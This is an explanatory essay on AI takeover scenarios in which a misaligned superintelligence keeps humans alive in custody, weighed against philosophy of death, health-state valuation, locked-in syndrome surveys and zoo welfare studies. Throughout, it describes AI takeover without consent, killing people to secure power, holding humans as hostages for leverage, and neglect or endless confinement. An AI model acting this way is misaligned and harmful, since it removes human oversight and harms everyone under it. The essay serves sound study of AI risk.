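# Human survival under AI control that is worse than extinction

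## Why a misaligned AI might keep humans alive

Most writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence concerns scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, takes over, and everyone dies. A smaller and more scattered literature considers scenarios in which the AI takes over and people survive on its terms. Some of those terms might be mild, but others could make the rest of a person's life worse for them than dying.

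A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict seriously with what its developers intended. In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world without human consent. Humans are in AI custody if they survive the takeover and the AI decides the conditions in which they live. Most authors assume that the AI is a superintelligence, meaning one that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain.

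An upload is a person's brain scanned and run as software. Writers disagree about whether a world of uploads with no living bodies contains any survivors, so it is unclear whether such a world is a case of custody or extinction. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, counts uploads as alive if they consented or would be fine with the change on reflection, and as dead otherwise. It also counts people as dead if the AI rewires them into extremely different people without their informed consent. Its death figures therefore include some outcomes that are custody under the definitions above.

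Custody also differs from s-risk (short for "suffering risk"), the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any on Earth so far. Custody might go terribly for the people now alive and end when they die, without approaching that scale. An s-risk need not involve humans, since an AI that had killed everyone could create enormous numbers of digital minds that suffer. The two would overlap if, for example, an AI made trillions of copies of uploaded people and treated the copies badly. Simulated humans with no causal link to anyone now living, whom Greenblatt sets aside when he defines extinction, would not be survivors in custody, though their suffering could still amount to an s-risk.

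### A short history of the idea

An early fictional example is Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), in which a supercomputer has killed all but a handful of people, whom it keeps alive to torment. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that if computers got control, humans would survive at their sufferance: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as ...". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from that remark and objects to the word "lucky".

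The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) includes such fates in a general classification of risks. It sorts risks by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (how badly each of them would fare). Intensity is either "endurable" or "terminal", and people can survive some terminal outcomes. Bostrom's examples include permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime prison sentence for a single person, and permanent enslavement for a larger group. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanent custody of the whole species would therefore qualify even if the takeover killed nobody.

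Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into anything greater. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", civilisation drifts slowly and irreversibly away from everything people value. A badly programmed superintelligence can produce a bang if someone gives it a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. It can also produce a shriek. Moore (2016), in a popular account of the scheme, compares that case with Ellison's story: the machine rules forever, its goals do nothing for human happiness, and people live on in misery.

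The scheme classes both death and lifelong imprisonment as "terminal", so it does not rank one against the other. Bostrom remarks in passing that counting a bang as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He was thinking of the philosophical view that it is better never to have been born, but the assumption would also be false if captivity were bad enough.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve futures with advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In both the "Conquerors" and "Zookeeper" scenarios, an AI is in full control. In "Conquerors", the AI judges humans to be a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they do not understand. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals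 and lament their fate.

### The default argument for extinction

Anyone who expects a misaligned AI to keep humans in a kind of zoo has to explain why it would not kill everyone instead. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that an AI truly indifferent to humans and all other sentient life would kill us. Whatever its goal, such an AI could achieve more of it with more energy and matter, and living things contain both. Burning the biosphere early would also let it expand sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry too far away.

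One reply is that Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of space, so the AI might leave the planet alone and mine asteroids. Soares answers that the sun is a large source of energy even if Earth is a small one. Once the AI has surrounded the sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere) or taken it apart, Earth freezes. An indifferent AI could take the sun and also harvest the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to harvest.

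Humans, having just built one superintelligence, might also build a rival to it. Soares thinks that an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to police them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every living human using a negligible share of its resources. If that is right, the AI would not need to kill everyone to prevent rivals, but it would have reason to watch people more closely than any prison ever has.

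Soares disputes the common argument that an AI might show humans mercy because humans keep animals. He says that the horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them. Cows survive largely because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful. An AI that could rearrange human bodies into better workers or trading partners would not have that limitation.

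As Soares says, all of this depends on the AI being indifferent to humans. He believes AIs will be, but treats that as a separate claim. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to the post, thinks that claim is the real point of dispute. Sparing humans would take a minute share of a powerful AI's resources, so even a faint preference for their survival or their death would outweigh whatever it gained from using them as raw material. This seems right, but it also means that an AI could act on a faint wish to do something unpleasant to humans as easily as on a faint wish to protect them.

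A faint preference for sparing humans would not save them in every case, because the AI must also be able to act on it without putting its other goals at too much risk. Christiano expects the main danger to come from conflict between powerful AIs, where a lead of a few days could decide who gets the resources. According to Redwood Research's notes, a weaker AI might also kill large numbers of people to make its takeover more likely to succeed.

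### Motives for sparing humans

The most discussed motive is a slight care for humans that the AI picks up in training. Humans feature prominently in training data, so an AI's preferences might come to include something about them. Christiano argues that preferences form messily and that few minds end up with simple, coherent goals. He notes that human societies devote far more than a trillionth of their resources to things like preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. Soares is much less hopeful because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

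In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that even if an AI cared a little about humans, its other preferences would distort that care. They compare such an AI to human conservationists, many of whom would, if they could, remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony from the nature they want to preserve. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

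Even a friendly-sounding goal such as "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants any wish with no safeguards, so humanity ends the first time someone wishes for its destruction. In their other examples, the AI satisfies people's spite and vengefulness along with their kindness and fills a small world with cruelty, or it holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They say explicitly that these examples are not predictions.

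A reader's reply to the Redwood Research notes uses invented numbers to show how an AI could have a strong motive to keep humans alive without a motive to make their lives good. Suppose an AI scores killing one human at −1, giving a star to humans at +10, and using a star itself at +1,000. Killing all eight billion people would lower its score by eight billion points, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so. But it would never give humans a star to use as they liked, because it scores using the star itself a hundred times higher. People under such an AI would be extremely safe and would get whatever they needed to stay alive. The reader thinks it plausible that they would be happy too, but the AI gets no points for their happiness.

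Another possible motive is trade with some other power that values humans. Aliens that the AI meets as it spreads through space might offer it something in exchange for humans or records of them. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two agents that can never communicate or affect each other predict what the other would do, and each does something the other wants because it expects the same in return. An AI might then spare humans on Earth because it predicts that a distant civilisation that cares about their survival will, in its own region, do something the AI values.

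Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about human survival. He says a tiny fraction of them could be enough if each offered the AI a modest amount to keep humans alive, but the AI would have to take such trades seriously, and it is not obvious that it would. Soares concedes that an AI might save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but says that one of the main theories of cooperation without contact has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. The reader with the invented numbers says the aliens would have to be kind in an unusual way, such that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for the loss of humanity.

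If such a trade did happen, the buyer would set the terms. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the same supplement, describes aliens who buy a copy of Earth's records and run digital humans in a kind of zoo for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humans live on after AI, though it would be debatable whether everyone had died. If some power cares what happens to humans, an AI can also threaten to hurt them, and Greenblatt thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

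The remaining motive for keeping humans alive is that they might be useful. During a takeover, an AI might want human allies for a transitional period. Later, humans would more likely be useful as a source of information. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter addressed to a future AI, appeals to option value. The AI will know far more later than it does now, and preserving humans may be easier than destroying them and recreating them if they turn out to matter. The letter adds that resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust the AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI that wanted interesting minds to study could build more interesting ones, and one that wanted a historical record could store a description of how people's atoms were arranged. Usefulness is therefore a weak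 reason to expect biological humans to survive, since an AI might need only records or an occasional emulation.

### What the motives leave open

Any of these motives would explain why an AI had kept people alive, but none by itself guarantees them a tolerable life. For each motive, the table lists the treatment that would satisfy it and the kind of harm it fails to prevent. The table splits slight care and usefulness into their variants.

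| Motive | Treatment that would satisfy it | What it leaves open | Route to a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight preference that humans not die | Food, air and shelter, possibly on a ruined Earth | Everything above subsistence | Neglect |
| Slight preference for something close to human welfare | Literal wish-granting, or edits that make people fit the AI's other preferences | Whether the people themselves would endorse the result | Wrong preferences about humans |
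| Usefulness as a source of knowledge | Observation, tests, repeated runs of emulated people | How much the subjects suffer | Experimentation |
| Leverage over a power that cares about humans | Keeping hostages who can still suffer | Whether the AI ever carries out the threat | Deliberate harm |
| Trade with a power that wants humans to exist | Storage or delivery on the buyer's terms | What the buyer wants them for | Confinement without end, or any of the others |
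| Usefulness as an option for later | Indefinite safekeeping | When, if ever, it stops | Confinement without end |

The table does not show that custody would usually be bad. It is easy to write a long list of ways a wish could go wrong, and the list's length is little evidence of how likely any item is. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up the idea of a good life along with the idea of staying alive, and if keeping humans alive takes few of its resources, keeping them comfortable probably does too. But a good outcome still requires the AI to aim at the right thing, and needing few resources does not make that more likely.

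Humans in custody would also be unable to correct the AI's mistakes. Sparrow draws here on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. On that view, the pets of kind owners are still unfree because they depend on the kindness continuing. This argument is about freedom and does not establish that a pet's life is worse than no life, but it does identify what humans would lose in custody. People can protest against a government that misjudges their interests and, as a last resort, overthrow it. If an AI that had taken over misunderstood what was good for the survivors, they could only hope that it cared enough to ask them.

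## What makes a life worse than death

A life is worse than death if living the rest of it would be worse for that person than dying. People in AI custody could lose their freedom, their plans and any say over their future and still be better off alive, so these losses alone do not necessarily make custody worse than death. This standard covers only the person's own good, not what their death would mean to others. It also does not cover how to add up the fates of billions of people, some of whom might fare well while others suffered.

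### Moments, remaining lives and whole lives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) distinguishes how well off someone is at a moment, over a stretch of time, and over a lifetime. Welfare over a period is positive if the good in it outweighs the bad, and negative if the bad outweighs the good. An experience can therefore be bad for someone at the time but good for them overall. In the entry's example, a dentist's drill hurts the patient but spares them months of toothache. Similarly, a terrible week in custody would make survival worse than death only if the time that followed did not make up for it.

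Looking at the whole life also gives the wrong answer, because much of that life may already have been lived. Suppose a woman has had forty years worth +40 to her when an AI takes over, and the AI then keeps her alive for twenty years worth −10. Her whole life comes to +30, which is good, but she would have been better off dying at forty, with +40. Suppose instead that a man's first forty years were worth −30 and his years in custody are worth +10. His whole life is bad, at −20, but dying at the takeover would have left him at −30.

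Survival is worse than death for someone exactly when the rest of their life would have negative value. If P is the value of their life so far and F is the value of what remains, their life totals P if they die now and P + F if they live on. The difference is F, regardless of P. The past can still affect F, since captivity is probably harder on someone who remembers freedom.

### Death as the loss of a future

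This way of comparing lives belongs to the deprivation account of death. Nagel (1970) argued in *Death* that if death is an evil, the evil lies in what it takes away, because the dead are not in any unpleasant condition. He points out that Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but that Shakespeare has not so far had more of the evil of death than Proust, even though he has been dead longer.

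If death is bad because of the good life it takes away, it can benefit someone whose remaining life would have been bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have prospered for 25 more years and then suffered for five, her death is bad for her. If she would instead have fared badly for 25 years and then had five that were good on balance, her death is good for her. The second case is relevant to custody because Hilda's life would eventually have improved, but too late and by too little to make up for the bad years before.

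Some medical ethicists also think a patient's life can be worse than death. *Surrogate Wars*, an article on end-of-life disputes, quotes a textbook in which Beauchamp and Childress argue that suffering and the loss of cognitive capacity can leave patients so badly off that "death is in their best interests".

The philosopher Ben Bradley defends the principle that an event is good or bad for someone to the extent that things go better or worse for them than in the closest possible world where it does not happen. A review of his book *Well-being and Death* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises this view. The verdict on custody depends heavily on which event one picks. If the event is the takeover, the closest world without it is probably one of ordinary human life, and custody could look terrible by comparison. If the event is the AI's decision to spare people, they are dead in the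 closest world without it. Only the second comparison bears on whether survival is worse than death, and custody is much more likely to come out better in it.

How bad the rest of a life has to be for death to be better also depends on what one thinks is good about living. Nagel holds that experience has positive value in itself, whether or not it is pleasant, so a life can be worth living even when the other good things in it don't outweigh the bad. He allows that enough suffering could perhaps outweigh the value of experience too. Epicurus thought that only pleasure was good in itself and only pain was bad in itself. Someone who agrees with him gives experience no value beyond its pleasure, and will therefore think some lives are not worth continuing when Nagel would think they are.

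People also disagree about harms that the victim does not notice. Nagel imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian who satisfies his few remaining desires. Nagel considers this a severe misfortune for him even though the man does not mind it. A sufficiently powerful AI could presumably do the same to everyone. But Nagel presents the case as a deprivation nearly as severe as death, which does not make it worse than death. The man has lost nearly everything he would have lost by dying, and he is not suffering, so it is hard to see what he would gain by dying. Someone who thinks he would be better off dead has to believe that his condition is degrading, and that this is bad enough for him to outweigh his contentment.

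The oldest objection to the deprivation account is that death cannot be good or bad for the person who dies. Epicurus argued that while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist, so there is nobody for death to affect. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, thinks this argument fails, but he describes a fallback for anyone who accepts it. Continuing to live can be good for a person even if dying would not be bad for them, and their death is then bad in a less personal way because it excludes that good. A footnote covers the reverse case, in which death is good in the same less personal way because it excludes something bad. An Epicurean can therefore agree that a dreadful captivity would be bad for the captive and that it would be better if it did not happen.

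A painful death is still harmful. If humanity died out by slow starvation, the suffering would count against extinction, and captivity would have to be that much worse for death to be preferable.

### How health economists score states worse than death

Health economists try to quantify how good or bad it is to live in different states of health, and respondents consider some of those states worse than being dead. A common method is the time trade-off, in which people say how much of their life they would give up to avoid a given state. On the resulting scale, full health is 1 and being dead is 0. *Valuing health-related quality of life* describes how researchers used this method, and a simpler one in which people choose between pairs of states, to produce a set of values for England.

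*Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes the conventional time trade-off, in which a respondent considers ten years in some state and names the number of healthy years, x, that would be equally good. The state's value is x/10. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten years in the state, the value is 0.7. Respondents can't answer with fewer than zero years, so this version can't measure how much worse than death a state is.

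Researchers used to value states worse than death with a second procedure, in which the time spent in the state varied. According to *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation*, people may think about the two tasks differently, which would put the positive and negative values on different scales. One large valuation study that used both procedures found a gap in the values around zero. *Time to tweak the TTO* adds that giving up one more year lowers the value of a state by more in the second procedure than in the first.

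The lead-time trade-off replaces both procedures with one. *One-to-one versus group setting for conducting computer-assisted TTO studies* describes the idea, which is to add healthy years to the start of both lives so that respondents have something to give up when the state itself is worse than death. With ten added years, the choice looks like this:

- Life A is x healthy years, followed by death.
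- Life B is ten healthy years, then ten years in the state, followed by death.

The interviewer looks for the x at which the respondent is indifferent between the two. If a healthy year is worth 1 and a year in the state is worth v, indifference means that

x = 10 + 10v, and so v = (x − 10)/10.

A respondent who is indifferent at x = 13 gives the state a value of 0.3. One who is indifferent at x = 6 gives it (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4. The second respondent would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten years in the state.

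The lowest possible answer is x = 0, which gives −1. A respondent who gives it would accept immediate death rather than live ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. Someone who would refuse the ten bad years even after a hundred healthy ones would also score −1. This limit depends on the lengths of time in the question. With L healthy years followed by t years in the state, the formula becomes (x − L)/t and the lowest possible value is −L/t, so ten healthy years followed by one bad year would allow values down to −10. But any version with a finite number of healthy years has a floor. The standard values are useful for measuring states moderately worse than death, but of little use for extreme suffering, which the worst custody scenarios involve.

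Adding healthy years caused other difficulties. Respondents struggled with the task and answered inconsistently, and the results depended on its framing. Researchers therefore developed a composite method, which uses the conventional question for states better than death and adds healthy years, or lead time, only for states worse than death.

The values also depend on the circumstances that respondents have in mind. *Does context matter?* reports an experiment in which people judged the same descriptions of health states either with no context or on the assumption that they were in palliative care, with three months to live and limited support. With the palliative care context, the share of states that came out worse than death rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia, from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland, and from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK. The score for "extreme pain" or "unable to wash" therefore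 depends partly on the life that people imagine around it. Nobody has asked respondents to imagine captivity under an AI.

Philosophers dispute whether a dead person has a welfare level of zero or no welfare level at all. The Stanford entry argues for the latter, because a corpse, like a bag of concrete, cannot fare well or badly. The trade-off method does not depend on the answer, because respondents compare one life with another, and a value of zero can mean that a year in the state makes a life neither better nor worse.

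### Asking people who expect such states and people who live in them

Most people who rate a state as worse than death have never been in it. Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, a critical-care physician, and her colleagues interviewed 180 inpatients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania who were closer to such states than the general public. All were at least 60 and had advanced cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette.

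The patients rated ten states on a five-point scale that ran from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* reports the main results:

- More than half said that bowel and bladder incontinence, or relying on a breathing machine to live, would be worse than death.
- More than half rated being unable to get out of bed, being confused all the time, relying on a feeding tube and needing care all the time as either worse than death or no better.
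- More than three quarters rated constant moderate pain, and being at home all day, as better than death.
- Fewer than 5% rated being in a wheelchair as worse than death.

These patients seem to have feared dependence and loss of control more than moderate pain. This seems to count against custody, since everyone in custody depends on the AI.

In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for the health-economics centre CHIBE, Rubin herself advises caution because most of the patients were not in the states they rated. People are poor at predicting how they would feel in a new situation, and they may adapt to things they once thought intolerable. Each question also described a single problem, and people who focus on one feature of a life tend to exaggerate its importance. Some patients may have pictured incontinence as part of a general decline, though it can occur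 alone.

It is also unclear how literally the patients meant their answers. None of the 180 had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records, though such treatment could leave them in the states they rated worse than death. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that patients change their minds as death approaches, that they expect to recover, and that doctors do not offer them the alternatives.

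A better test would be to ask people already in a state that others dread. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) did this in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, which surveyed members of a French association for people with the condition. Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. It leaves people fully conscious but almost entirely paralysed and unable to speak. In its classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Nearly all of them depend on others for daily life.

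The researchers asked each person to rate their present well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome. A score of zero or above counted as happy. Of the 65 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 47 (72%) were happy, with a median score of +3, and 18 (28%) were unhappy, with a median of −4. The median time since the onset of the syndrome was eight years.

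A negative score on this scale does not mean that a life is worse than death. Someone at −4 feels almost as bad as in the worst period they remember, and they may well have been right to live through that period. The answers about dying are more direct evidence. Of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia, four (7%) wanted it. But 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, including about half of those who called themselves happy. Bruno and colleagues say this makes the happy answers harder to interpret. Perhaps people can find life worth living from day to day without wanting others to prolong it at every opportunity.

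### Adaptation and missing answers

On their face, the two studies suggest that outsiders are too pessimistic. Most of Rubin's patients thought needing care all the time would be no better than death, while most of the locked-in respondents needed such care and said they were happy. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and scales, and their participants had different illnesses and lived in different countries. But other research suggests the same. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than their relatives and caregivers assumed.

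The usual explanation is that people adapt, and may come to value other things when they can no longer do what they used to value. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy respondents had done this, while the unhappy ones could not let go of the needs of their former lives. This would fit their finding that people who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy.

The same finding would appear if nobody adapted but unhappy people died sooner. They might be more prone to complications, receive less vigorous treatment, or decide more often to end treatment, leaving mostly happy people among the long-term survivors. Following the same people over time helps separate the two explanations. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) tracked patients' quality of life over six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities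 in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of the 39 patients surveyed in both 2007 and 2013 reported that their quality of life was stable or had improved. This makes it less likely that early deaths explain the whole finding, but such a study still misses people who died or stopped answering.

The original survey was also missing many people. Bruno and colleagues invited 168 people, of whom 91 replied, and excluded 26 replies that lacked answers about quality of life. The excluded respondents had more physical pain than the others. If all 103 people outside the final sample had been unhappy, the happy share would have been 47 out of 168, or 28%, instead of 72%. That assumption is extreme, but the researchers think most of the likely biases made the group look happier than it was. Respondents also needed a helper to communicate their answers, and it may be hard to tell the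 person who looks after you that you are miserable.

The evidence suggests that severe disability and dependence do not by themselves make most lives worse than death, and that people who have not experienced them tend to overestimate how bad they are. It does not show that people can adapt to anything. Most of the locked-in respondents lived at home and had a partner, and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. An AI's captives might have none of this. If the AI also prevented them from dying, early deaths would not reduce the number of unhappy captives, and anyone who failed to adapt would remain in that condition.

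### Four criteria for judging custody

The sections on the separate routes use four criteria: intensity, duration, the chance of relief and the option to die. The first three determine the value of the remaining life, F, and the fourth limits how far below zero F can fall.

Intensity is how bad each period is for the person. The results above are moderately reassuring about dependence and loss of movement, but much less so about severe pain. Almost all the clinicians interviewed for *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* regarded intractable suffering as worse than death. They were describing other people's experience, so they may have made the same mistakes as other outsiders. But the happy locked-in patients apparently turned to new interests, and someone in continuous agony may be unable to do that, so it would be rash to assume the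 clinicians are wrong about such cases.

The total value of a life depends on how long each state lasts as well as how good or bad it is. Suppose a captive lives for 32 more years in a state worth −0.4 a year. If each bad year counts the same regardless of how many came before it, the total is −12.8. If the captive instead spends two years in that state and then thirty in a state worth 0.7 a year, the total is −0.8 + 21 = +20.2. Someone who judged these two lives after the first two years would see no difference between them.

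The chance of relief matters because captives would not know which of these lives they were in. With these numbers, survival is better than death in expectation if the chance of relief after two years is above 12.8/33, or about 39%. For human patients, relief may come from treatment, adaptation or a change in circumstances, but none of these is certain even when the people in charge want to help. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents reported pain, and most of those 25 had not told their clinicians. Eighteen of the 25 were receiving treatment and described it as moderately effective. Captives in pain would need the AI to notice their pain and care about it.

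The option to die is the ability of a person in custody to refuse further life. Someone who can die at any time can limit their suffering to what they have already endured, but they may die just before their life would have improved. Doctors and ethicists already disagree about how to weigh these risks. Because well-being can take up to a year to settle after someone develops locked-in syndrome, Bruno and colleagues propose a waiting period before doctors act on a request to die. BioEdge reports that the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected strongly to making depressed patients wait. Both positions limit how long a patient would have to suffer before being allowed to die, but an AI that refused to let people die would remove that limit.

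## Neglect by an indifferent custodian

An AI that has taken over might have a weak preference that humans not die, but no preference about how they live. Such an AI would presumably keep them alive with as few resources as possible and use the rest for its other goals. People might then suffer even though nobody wants them to, because the least resource-intensive way to keep eight billion people alive may not give them lives that anyone would want.

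### What it costs to keep people alive

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks three arrangements by cost, measured as a share of everything the AI could eventually reach:

- Preserving Earth is the most expensive, though he thinks it would probably still cost less than a billionth.
- Keeping physical humans alive without preserving Earth is cheaper.
- Keeping people only as uploads is the cheapest, at perhaps a trillionth or even less.

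An AI with a very weak motive to preserve humans might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in shelters. It could build at full speed until it had enough factories to make the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume building. The people inside would rely on machines for air, water and food, and they would have nowhere else to go.

Greenblatt expects that keeping physical humans alive would set the AI back mostly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Some galaxies would move out of reach during the delay. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, and in a comment below the essay he estimates that one is lost for every few years of delay. If the AI loses one every three years, a month's delay would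 lose it about 1/36 of a galaxy, or seven trillionths of the total, which is well below Greenblatt's billionth.

Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks that a very weak motive might not be enough if rival AIs were racing each other. He adds that it might also fail if the AI were so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it, or if the AI never got round to saving people, since human organisations, at least, are bad at acting on tiny priorities unconnected to anything else they do. All of these cases would lead to extinction rather than a miserable survival.

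### Why a low price does not secure a gift

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that an AI would not necessarily spare Earth just because doing so took only a billionth or so of its resources. If an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, it would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy by leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he doesn't, because he has no wish to. He could also spend it on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says that what he does with the money depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on the size of his fortune.

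Commenters objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, and that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. These are fair criticisms of the example, but Arnault chose which charities to support, and an AI would likewise have to care about humans in particular before it mattered how little it would give up to spare them.

Greenblatt accepts that the AI needs some motive, so he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how likely a weak one is. The kind of weak motive also matters. An AI might set aside a fixed share of its resources, as some people give a tenth of their income to a church, and a billionth would then be a very small share to ask for. Alternatively, it might put a fixed value on human survival and compare that with what it would have to give up. A billionth of four billion galaxies is four galaxies, each with roughly a hundred billion stars,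 and an AI of this kind might well prefer the galaxies.

The imaginary AI described earlier, which would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing everyone, is of the second kind. On the rough figures above, it would lose nearly three billion stars by delaying a month. It would therefore wait about two hours for people to get into the shelters, then go ahead whether or not they were inside. That AI would keep people safe only if it could do so by giving up far less than Greenblatt expects.

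Yudkowsky's essay also includes a figure for how little power bare survival requires. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity runs on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing food and recycling air would add a lot to that, but an AI that cared only about keeping human bodies alive could still take nearly all of the sunlight for itself.

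### Whether comfort would be nearly free

Once an AI has accepted the delay and built the shelters needed to keep people alive, providing decent food, medicine, privacy and a garden would take few extra resources. Suppose these comforts increase the AI's total sacrifice by one per cent. An AI would then keep people alive but deny them comfort to save resources only if it were willing to make the sacrifice needed for survival but not one 1.01 times as large. An AI's concern for humans could be a billion times stronger or weaker than this, so it is unlikely to fall in such a narrow range. The AI would also have far more resources after the initial rush, and could improve the shelters later with almost no effect on its other plans.

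Nesov reaches a similar conclusion. He expects humanity to survive with a tiny share of the universe's resources and no prospect of more, but to live well within that share. He thinks a mature superintelligence is limited by matter and computing power, not by technology or the quality of its infrastructure, so once it has set some matter aside for humans, it has no reason to arrange that matter badly. He contrasts this with factory farming, where animals suffer as a side effect of extracting something useful from them, because a superintelligence would have nothing useful to extract from humans.

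This rules out only one cause of suffering. A dog locked in an empty house also suffers, though its owner gains nothing from it. Nesov says his argument depends on the AI being at least slightly aligned with humanity's interests. He compares it to humans who come across a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and would not want it to go extinct or be treated poorly, if preventing this took trivial resources and was completely safe. But these humans already care how the octopuses are treated, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute, that an AI which cares whether humans survive will also care how well they live.

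The argument from the narrow band has the same weakness, because it treats the AI's concern as a single quantity and assumes that slightly more of it would make people comfortable. If the AI's preference is only that people stay alive, a stronger preference would make their survival more secure. The AI might build thicker walls, install spare generators and keep a closer watch on anyone who seemed likely to harm themselves, yet still provide nothing to relieve a migraine.

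A preference only for human survival would be oddly narrow in an AI that came to care about people through human writing. But a rule against killing, or a trade in which the buyer asked only for living humans, could easily leave out welfare, because it is much easier to define and check whether someone is alive than whether they are doing well. The comfort argument therefore seems fairly good for an AI that cares about people directly, and much weaker for one that keeps them alive because of a rule or a bargain.

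A superintelligence could devote even fewer resources to humanity. Nesov concedes in the comments that it might not even upload people, and might instead recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Everyone alive today would be dead, so this would be extinction followed by the creation of new people.

### Zoo animals with enough to eat

Zoos give animals food, medical care and protection from predators, and their keepers generally want them to do well, but some species still do badly. Clubb and Mason (2003), in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, found that carnivores that roam widely in the wild were more prone to repetitive behaviour such as pacing, and lost more of their infants in captivity. They concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep these animals or phase out keeping them. According to Scientific American's *Zoo Life Problematic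 for Peripatetic Carnivores*, their data covered 35 carnivores, and a typical polar bear enclosure was a millionth the size of the animal's minimum home range. *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?* cites a Clubb and Mason analysis of 20 species, in which tigers paced for an average of 16.4% of the observed time and 32% of their infants died.

Later work suggests that a lack of space, the obvious explanation, is wrong. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023) used data on pacing from 456 animals of 27 species, and on deaths before the age of one from 13,518 births across 42 species. Species with large home ranges still paced more, but home range explained only about 18% of the variation in pacing between species and did not predict early deaths.

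The researchers then tested twelve features of life in the wild that might go along with a large home range, including body size, reliance on hunting and the distance an animal travels each day. The best predictor was the ratio of daily to annual travel. An animal with a low ratio uses a small part of its range at a time, then moves on to another part. This ratio explained 63% of the variation in pacing. Without polar bears, which had an unusually large influence on that result, it explained 44% of the variation in pacing and 16% of the variation in early deaths.

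Bandeli and colleagues infer that larger enclosures, running wheels and simulated hunting will probably not solve the underlying problem. Itinerant animals constantly meet unfamiliar things, work out where to find food and decide whether to stay or go. They may therefore need more control over their surroundings, more novelty or more mental challenge, although nobody has established which matters most. If this is right, zoos that cared about their animals' welfare spent years making the wrong improvements.

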